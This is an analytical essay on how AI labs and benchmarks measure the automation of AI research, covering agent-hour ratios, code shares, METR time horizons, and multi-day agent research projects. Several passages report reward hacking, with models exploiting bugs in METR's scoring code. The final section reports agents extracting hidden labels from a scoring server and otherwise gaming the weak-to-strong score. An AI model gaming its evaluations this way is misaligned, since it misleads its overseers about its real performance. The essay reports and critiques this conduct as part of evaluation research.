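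If the agent finishes its steps instantly and nobody has to check them, the cycle shrinks from 20 hours to 14, making it 20 ÷ 14 = 1.43 times as fast. That is the most the agent can achieve by taking over these steps. If the 50% were a share of hours, the pace would double. If the researcher spends two hours explaining the task and checking the work, the cycle takes 16 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.25. If each cycle also includes 30 hours of waiting for a training run, even an agent that works instantly and needs no checking only cuts the total from 50 hours to 44, a speed-up of 1.14.

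An agent's share of working hours can also understate how much it speeds up a project, because the agent may remove time spent waiting for colleagues. MiniMax says the steps its agent handles could previously have required several researchers from different teams. Waiting two days for a colleague to look at a bug adds almost nothing to the hours worked but delays the experiment by two days.

Even an accurate figure for M2.7's share of one team's labour would leave out most of what MiniMax spends on research. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), MiniMax reported research and development costs of $296.9 million and attributed the increase over the previous year mainly to cloud computing for training. Pay for all 568 employees, including those outside research, came to $68.9 million, which would be less than a quarter of research spending even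 if every employee were a researcher. These costs don't show which input limits progress.

Readers would need to know whether the 30 to 50% is a share of steps, hours or something else, and which teams and dates it covers. They would also need to know how MiniMax counted joint work and work that people had to redo, and whether the figure describes what the agent did or what it could do. The most useful addition for judging speed would be the average time from an idea to a usable result, before and after MiniMax introduced the agent, for experiments of similar difficulty.

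## How much of the work do Anthropic and OpenAI say their models do?

Six weeks before MiniMax released M2.7, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) made a similar claim, describing the coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The research team used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run, and to build applications that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from its predecessors'. The engineering team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to adapt the model's harness and find bugs. During the launch, the model added and removed GPUs as traffic changed.

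GPT-5.3-Codex helped measure its own usefulness. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work it did per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching rules to count things like clarifying questions and unhappy replies, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report.

Debugging a training run contributes more directly to new weights than editing a harness does. But OpenAI gave no share or multiple for any of this work, so much the same description could apply to a model that fixed three bugs and to one that did most of the job. Both companies have since published figures, Anthropic in June, September and October 2026 and OpenAI in September.

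### Lines of code

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic calculates the 80% figure by dividing the lines of production code it can trace to Claude by all the lines merged to production. It considers the result conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and because the total includes files that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also publicly estimated the share at 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure leaves out. Both figures are shares of code, and State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a social media post that mistook one for a share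 of people.

The other well-known figure is that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's introduction to the same essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead. The multiple can't be exactly eight for both periods, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose, so including 2025 would raise the baseline.

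Together, the 80% and the eightfold increase imply that most of Claude's code is code Anthropic would not have produced at its old pace. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, of which Claude writes 640. Claude has replaced at most the 100 lines the engineer used to write, so at least 540 of its lines are extra. The value of the 80% therefore depends on what that extra code is worth.

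Some of the code that AI writes is clearly valuable. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Other code may be worth much less. Kwa suggests that AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and that code for some projects might be worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also write code with agents partly because it's fun. Redwood Research made a similar argument in October 2025, guessing that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

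Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and research staff it polled in March estimated their own gain at about fourfold. The company also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines of code. Code output has also grown outside AI companies. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved batches of changes) in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

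In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues), which followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters added much more code after the switch. Anthropic's staff deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code.

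That last result is some evidence that the extra code isn't junk, although useless code can also go undeleted for years. Another weakness of the comparison, which the study acknowledges, is that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Someone about to start a project with a lot of programming has a good reason to adopt an agent that week, and would have written more code anyway.

### Hours, tokens and experiments

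Wilmers and colleagues also report that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees start and direct, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, adds that these ratios leave out fully autonomous agents. The combined hours of both kinds of agent first passed employees' hours in March.

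OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar ratio. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. A workday here is eight hours, so 3.1 agent-workdays is almost 25 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

Anthropic's figure of 19 and OpenAI's figure of 3.1 are not directly comparable because the companies count different things. Anthropic's figure covers only interactive agents, while OpenAI's covers total agent runtime in most of the tools its researchers use. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

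An hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, either. An agent might do a day's programming in that hour, or spend it on an approach that fails. A researcher might also have three agents attempt the same task and keep only the best attempt. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

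Agents also spend a lot of time idle. The Korean summary reports that about 80% of the time in Anthropic's interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead reports that waiting for people causes 80% of delays, which is a different quantity. Anthropic describes its ratio as one of hours "worked", which suggests that it excludes waiting time. If it includes waiting time, and the 80% also applies to researchers' sessions, agents would be active for less than four of the 19 hours.

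Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent costs little, while the attention of the people it is waiting for is scarce. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The share of work spent managing agents has risen from 10% to 22%, and any estimate of the time agents save should subtract the time spent managing them.

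OpenAI also reports that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, now uses more than $600 of model output a day through agents, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not on its own costs. They also don't measure results, since an agent that fails to find a bug can use as many tokens as one that finds it.

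The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest in data going back to January 2025. Codex use also grew, but OpenAI notes that its computing power increased significantly too. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments even without help from agents, so the trend doesn't show how much Codex contributed.

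OpenAI's most convincing measurement may be the decline in researchers' requests for technical help. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for them, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests have moved to. Several teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments report falling attendance, and one has stopped holding them. An agent can't inflate these numbers by writing more code or running for longer. However, they cover only troubleshooting, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time researchers save.

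### Finished tasks

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds at what its staff ask for. It sorts sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The success rate on these problems reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

Another Claude judges each session, counting it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing any correction. This test is strict, since a single correction is enough to fail a session, but a session can still pass with a mistake that neither the user nor the judge notices. The judge may well miss the same things as the agent because both are Claude models.

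Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected Claude, redirected it or taken over from it less and less often, including on the hardest tasks. This could be because Claude makes fewer mistakes, or because people, who already struggle to review all the new code, check less of its work. The tasks may also have changed as people learn what to ask for and how to ask. Anthropic says changes in workload cause short-term fluctuations. None of these effects alone seems large enough to explain a rise of 50 percentage points, but the 76% figure is less certain than the direction of the trend.

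OpenAI uses an AI classifier for the same purpose. It found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI defines by how long a person would take to do the task. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably inflates the success rates, because a research task with no clear outcome is likely to be hard.

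The two companies also define success differently. OpenAI can count a task as a success even if a person had to step in. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Many of those tasks would probably have counted as failures under Anthropic's rule.

These data also relate to the goal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set in October 2025 of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

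Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result. The announcement is still plausible despite the frequent interventions, because human interns need direction too. But the definition includes no success rate, so a system could arguably meet it by completing one in five of these multi-day tasks or nearly all of them. OpenAI doesn't say what result would have counted as missing the goal, so nobody else can tell by how much it succeeded.

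### Research decisions

A high success rate on tasks that people choose shows little about whether a model could choose them. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability with real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. The test worked as follows:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track.
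2. It showed a Claude model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next.
3. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

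A rough calculation shows how much the selection of decisions matters. Suppose a quarter of the decisions in a session are detours and the rest are strong moves. A model that beats the researcher on 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves would win 31% overall. Detours would have to make up about 68% of the decisions for it to win half. These figures are only illustrative, because real sessions also contain many decisions that are neither, and the 20% describes several models rather than Mythos Preview alone. Nobody knows during a session which kind of decision they are facing, so a researcher who always followed the model's advice would avoid some detours but also abandon many good ideas.

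Hindsight distorts both results. The judge knows how the researcher's choice turned out, and even a sensible choice can turn out badly, but the judge has to imagine the outcome of the model's suggestion because nobody tried it. This helps the model on the detours and the researcher on the strong moves. Comparing different models on the same 129 moments avoids most of these problems, and Anthropic presents the test mainly as a way to track progress over time. The improvement from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 more wins, which is encouraging for a few months' work but small.

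OpenAI classifies what its agents write, using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. The list divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the agents' tokens went on research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of tokens.

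However, token counts are a poor measure of how much planning agents do. Choosing between two experiments might take one sentence, while programming the chosen one takes thousands of lines, so planning could be a small share of agents' tokens even if they made many of the decisions. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still choose what to prioritise, which ideas and results deserve more work, and whether a system should be scaled up, paused or released.

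Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index meant to measure who is in charge of the work. The index uses another Epoch AI scale, which runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI leadership, to full autonomy. When AI leads, it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

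Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. To measure this, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy whose lowest level has 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude instance assigned the levels of AI involvement.

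The share's rise from 1% to 26% in six months may not continue at the same rate, which would take it to 100% within about another year and a half. The index counts work that has crossed a threshold, so if many kinds of work are just below it, a modest improvement in the model can push many of them over at once. The remaining kinds may be much harder. Roughly two thirds of the work was at the level of collaboration but not yet leadership, so the share could keep rising quickly for a while, but that wouldn't show that Claude was any closer to full autonomy.

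The 26% also depends on how Anthropic weights the work. Choosing the company's next big training run and renaming files for an experiment could each be one category, although the first affects the pace of progress far more. Depending on the measure, Claude's share of the work at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 could be given as over 90% (collaboration), over 80% (production code), 26% (leadership) or zero (full autonomy).

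| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Judge | What could inflate (↑) or deflate (↓) it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code: over 80% | Production lines traced to Claude | All lines merged to production | None; automatic attribution | ↑ Wordy or low-value code<br>↓ Gaps in attribution; auto-generated files in the total |
| Anthropic's code per engineer: 8× | Lines merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | The same measure in 2024 | None; a count | ↑ Wordy code; projects that were not worth doing before<br>↓ Valuable changes that need few lines |
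| Anthropic's agent hours: 6 to 1, or 19 to 1 in research | Hours worked by interactive agents | Hours worked by employees | None; usage records | ↑ Failed or duplicate attempts; waiting time, if included<br>↓ No autonomous agents; agents that work faster than people |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays: 3.1 to 1 | Agent runtime in the research organisation, in eight-hour days | Workdays of human labour there | None; usage records | ↑ Failed or duplicate attempts<br>↓ Tools missing from the data; agents that work faster than people |
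| Claude Code's success on open-ended problems: 76% | Sessions that clearly succeeded without correction | Sessions at the highest level of difficulty | Claude | ↑ Mistakes that nobody notices; easier requests<br>↓ Sessions that fail over one small correction |
| OpenAI's intervention rate: over half | Successful 4–8 hour tasks with at least one intervention | All successful 4–8 hour tasks | AI classifier | ↑ Minor guidance, if it counts as intervention<br>↓ Less checking by researchers |
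| Next-step test: 64% | Moments when the judge preferred the model's suggestion | 129 moments when the researcher took a detour | Claude, with hindsight | ↑ Selection of the researcher's weak choices<br>↓ Good suggestions that the judge fails to recognise |
| Research that Claude leads: 26% | Work at the "AI leads" level | All the AI research and development that Anthropic measured | Claude | ↑ Many minor categories; a generous judge<br>↓ Work just below the threshold |

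## What do tests of research ability measure?

Company figures such as Anthropic's 76% success rate come from real work, which changes as staff learn what to hand over. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model, and often skilled people too, the same tasks and scoring them the same way. This requires tasks with a clear goal and a computable score, and much research has neither.

### Competitions, timed engineering and replication

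MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. In one, the agent receives thousands of sentences by three horror writers, each labelled with its author, and must predict who wrote each sentence in a new set. It writes a program that trains a model and outputs a probability for each writer. The benchmark's software scores these predictions and compares the score with the competition's original leaderboard, and a high enough place earns a medal.

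When OpenAI launched MLE-bench in October 2024, its best agent won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. Most later results, including MiniMax's for M2.7, cover only the 22 easier competitions of the Lite version. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in a harness they had built, and it won medals in 16 of those 22, or 72.7%. MiniMax had listed the same score for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two tests used different harnesses and budgets, so the equal scores don't show that progress stopped. Using the same model and limit of 100 attempts, Tam and colleagues scored 22% higher with their harness than with an older one, averaged over MLE-bench and a second benchmark. A medal rate therefore measures the combination of model, harness and budget.

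The tasks in RE-Bench are closer to the work of an AI company. *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, METR's paper on the benchmark, describes seven environments in which people and agents work under the same conditions. In each environment, they get a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to score their progress. In one, the starting solution is a script that fine-tunes a language model, and the task is to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

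METR compared agents with 71 attempts by human experts. When the test launched in November 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents improved quickly at first but gained little from extra time. METR's scale sets the starting solution at 0 and a good reference solution at 1, so experts who have barely improved on the starting solution after two hours score close to 0, and a small lead over them can be a large multiple of their score.

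Two other benchmarks test whether an agent can reproduce published research. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets a paper's code and data, reruns the code and checks that the results match. Much of the difficulty is getting someone else's software to work. Anthropic says that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning they scored close to 100%.

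PaperBench is harder because the agent gets the paper without the code and has to write its own. OpenAI chose 20 machine-learning papers and worked with their authors to break each replication into small requirements, more than 8,000 in all. One might be that the code implements a particular training method, and another that the results match a trend in the paper. A language model checks each requirement. The best agent at launch, in April 2025, scored 21%, while people with machine-learning PhDs reached 41% on a few of the papers after 48 hours. These scores are weighted shares of the requirements met, so an agent could score 21% without fully replicating any paper.

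In all four benchmarks, the agent starts with a question someone else chose. In the replication tasks, it also starts with an idea already known to work, whereas researchers never know in advance whether an idea will work.

### A fifty-two-fold speed-up

Anthropic tests each model it releases on a task that resembles the fine-tuning task in RE-Bench. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

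The 52 compares the running time of one small program before and after Claude's changes. It does not mean that AI makes training 52 times faster, or that Claude is 13 times as good as a researcher. If the program originally took 52 minutes, the researcher's version would take 13 minutes, saving 39, and Claude's would take one minute, saving 12 more. The researcher also had at most a day, and nobody knows how far the same person would get in a week.

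The starting code matters even more. If one person can make a program four times as fast in a working day, the program had a lot of waste. Companies' engineers work on their real training code all the time, so it has much less waste left to find.

The multiples are much smaller when the starting point is better. KernelBench, the second benchmark that Tam and colleagues used, has agents rewrite the low-level programs that run on GPUs and compares the results with the default speed of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that many engineers have already tuned. GPT-6 Sol's best result was an average speed-up of 2.34 times. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began from an earlier record. Most of their gains came from cutting training from 10.5 passes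 over the data to between 9 and 9.75, a reduction of 7 to 14%. Fable, a later Claude model, did better by introducing ideas of its own.

Even a real 52-fold speed-up in training code would not make AI progress 52 times as fast, because it would act like a large increase in computing power, which is only one input to research. The test does support Anthropic's narrower conclusion that Claude is now superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment.

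### Time horizons

A score of 70% on one benchmark can't be compared with 40% on another. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed a common scale, the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.
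2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%, and it is always shorter.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%, which makes *b* roughly 0.6. The curve then predicts that the model will succeed on about 40% of attempts at 24-hour tasks and 30% at 48-hour tasks, but fail about a quarter of attempts at two-hour tasks.

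Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, including the RE-Bench environments. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* mentions a typical eight-hour task, which is to speed up a Python program by using a GPU. The people METR times are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often be faster. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

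GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance of success on every task of about that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days, but in recent years the doubling time has been closer to four months. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two and a half months later. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

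The "at least" is there because METR was running out of long tasks. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. When a model passes nearly every task, the few it fails determine the estimate.

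The result also becomes more sensitive to the statistical analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found larger uncertainties in the human times. A systematic error as large as the variation in people's speed would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more trustworthy than any single horizon.

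Successive doublings of a model's time horizon may still not reflect equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes with only a modest gain in ability.

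Results also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *研究*, the Chinese version of its list of research, includes an April 2026 study using a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which agents completed programming tasks that would take people weeks, such as rebuilding a 16,000-line program. At the time, the best models' measured horizons on METR's main suite were around 12 hours. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* relays two explanations METR suggested for the gap: MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification that they can check their work against, and AI companies may already train models on similar tasks. The article also used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks on various properties, and concluded that simple, measurable properties don't explain very well which tasks are easy for AI.

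### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of evaluations of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, which adds that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure.

METR's update still compares models' success on tasks with the time people take to do them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some of the new tasks test judgement that AI would need to automate AI research. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rate the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments, which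 have no answer key.

Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did much worse on tasks that tested judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments.

The evaluation-design result is striking because designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research. METR's staff do it for a living, which makes them well qualified to judge the designs but may also make them hard to please. How bad a score of zero is depends on how many designs they would have accepted from a capable newcomer. The philosophy task is further from AI research, but researchers constantly have to decide which of several arguments to believe. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks,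 and thought much more work was needed.

One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can score, and nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. Automatic benchmarks also favour tasks that software can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in areas where answers are harder to check.

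Adding longer or more open-ended tasks to METR's suite makes measurement harder. Long tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Estimating the times is cheaper, but the scale then depends on guesses about work nobody has timed. Open-ended tasks need experts to read and rate the output, which is slow, and the experts may disagree.

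Cheating by models adds to evaluators' work. METR reported in June 2025 that models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. Several people now review suspicious attempts, and a time-horizon evaluation that should in theory take about a day of computing usually takes at least one to two weeks. New models arrive every few weeks, so evaluators can easily fall behind. Falling behind also matters for safety, because companies cite low scores as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and they can no longer do so once models pass the test.

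### Passing a test and doing useful work

Automatic scoring can be too generous even for ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a bug fix succeeds if the project's tests pass. In March 2026, METR asked the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, to review passing fixes by recent agents. METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them. If the same proportion applied to Beam's score of 81.1, about 40% of its attempts would produce a fix that maintainers would merge.

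A fix can pass the tests and still be bad code. In an earlier study from August 2025, METR found that agents' code often scored well but wasn't ready for use because of poor formatting, poor code quality or missing tests. These defects matter because other people have to read and maintain the code, but some are quick to repair.

The main reply to the March finding, which METR makes itself, is that better prompting and human feedback could close some of the gap. Human contributors usually get comments on a rejected fix and try again. The reply is fairly convincing for formatting and missing tests, because a team can write its rules into the harness once and apply them to every later task. Feedback takes more human time. If a maintainer has to explain what is wrong with each fix, the agent succeeds more often, but each success takes more of the maintainer's time, which a benchmark that reports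 only the success rate leaves out. The finding is better evidence that benchmark scores overstate what agents do unaided than that agents are of little use.

Better models have not removed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on Epoch AI's capability index, a combined measure of many benchmarks.

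In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between tests and real work in hours. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of task their models handle in real internal work. Naam compares these with METR-style horizons for the same models, both at 80% success, and finds that the test horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend.

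These ratios are rough. Naam used estimates of horizons extrapolated from capability-index scores, not measured by METR, and they lie beyond the range where METR trusts its own measurements. Employees also give agents vague or even impossible requests, which benchmark designers try to remove. Even if the ratios were ten times too large, horizons on tests would still be three or four times as long as those on real work.

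A more direct way to measure usefulness is to test people and models together. METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese version of its research notes, describes a pilot from November 2026 that randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own time to speed up a fine-tuning script. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups should come from the models or from chance, not from the choice of project. This design measures how much more people achieve with a new model than with an old one, but measuring the full researcher uplift would require a third group working without AI.

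## Can AI agents run a research project from start to finish?

Most benchmark tasks end after a few hours with a single submission. In several projects from 2026, agents spent days or weeks on one research problem, choosing each experiment based on earlier results. People still set up these projects, and the decisions they left to the agents varied from project to project.

The main test of such a project is whether its gains also appear on a measure that was not used in the search. A loop that runs hundreds of experiments to raise one score will find ways to exploit flaws in the score as well as good ideas.

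### Two systems from 2025

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that tests its rewrites instead. An agent edits its own code, software scores the new version on programming tasks, and an archive keeps earlier versions as starting points for later edits. Over 80 rounds, the system's score on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code also gets better at rewriting its own.

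Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used a similar search to improve algorithms. Gemini models proposed changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator selected which versions to keep. AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of Gemini's training software by 23%, but this cut total training time by only about 1% because the rest of the training ran at its old speed.

### Nine agents and a supervision problem

In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a version of this problem if they ever have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, turned it into a task with a score:

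1. A small model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and then labels new examples.
2. A model eight times as large trains on these labels, some of which are wrong.
3. Software measures the larger model's accuracy on separate test examples.

The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers, (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*). Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If *w* were 60% and *c* were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean the strong model reached 64.6% accuracy, and a score of 0.97 would mean it reached 79.4%.

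Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could invent methods, write code, train models and share findings on a forum. The correct labels stayed on a remote server that returned only scores. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents started with the two researchers' code and worked for 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days, compared with 14 days for the researchers combined. The Decoder reports that METR valued skilled work at $150 an hour in a later study of a different training problem. At that rate, the researchers' labour would cost $16,800 before computing, so the agents got a much higher score for roughly the same money.

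People also gave each agent a vague direction to start from, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon converged on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. A fixed workflow hurt the agents' results. Without one, they ran tests that needed little compute before starting a full training run.

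The best method also worked on two other kinds of data, scoring 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second method Anthropic tried scored 0.75 on maths but made the code results worse. Both tests used the same small models as before.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so Anthropic may never have tested the 0.97 method in production. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they extracted the larger model's preferences too crudely. There is no evidence yet that the agents' ideas scale, though a single failed attempt is only weak evidence that they don't.

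### When the score stops tracking the target

Some of the agents' methods raised the score without solving the supervision problem. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and chose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

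Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours. Even honest use of the server caused a problem, because agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best on the test examples. The results on maths and code are therefore more informative than the 0.97.

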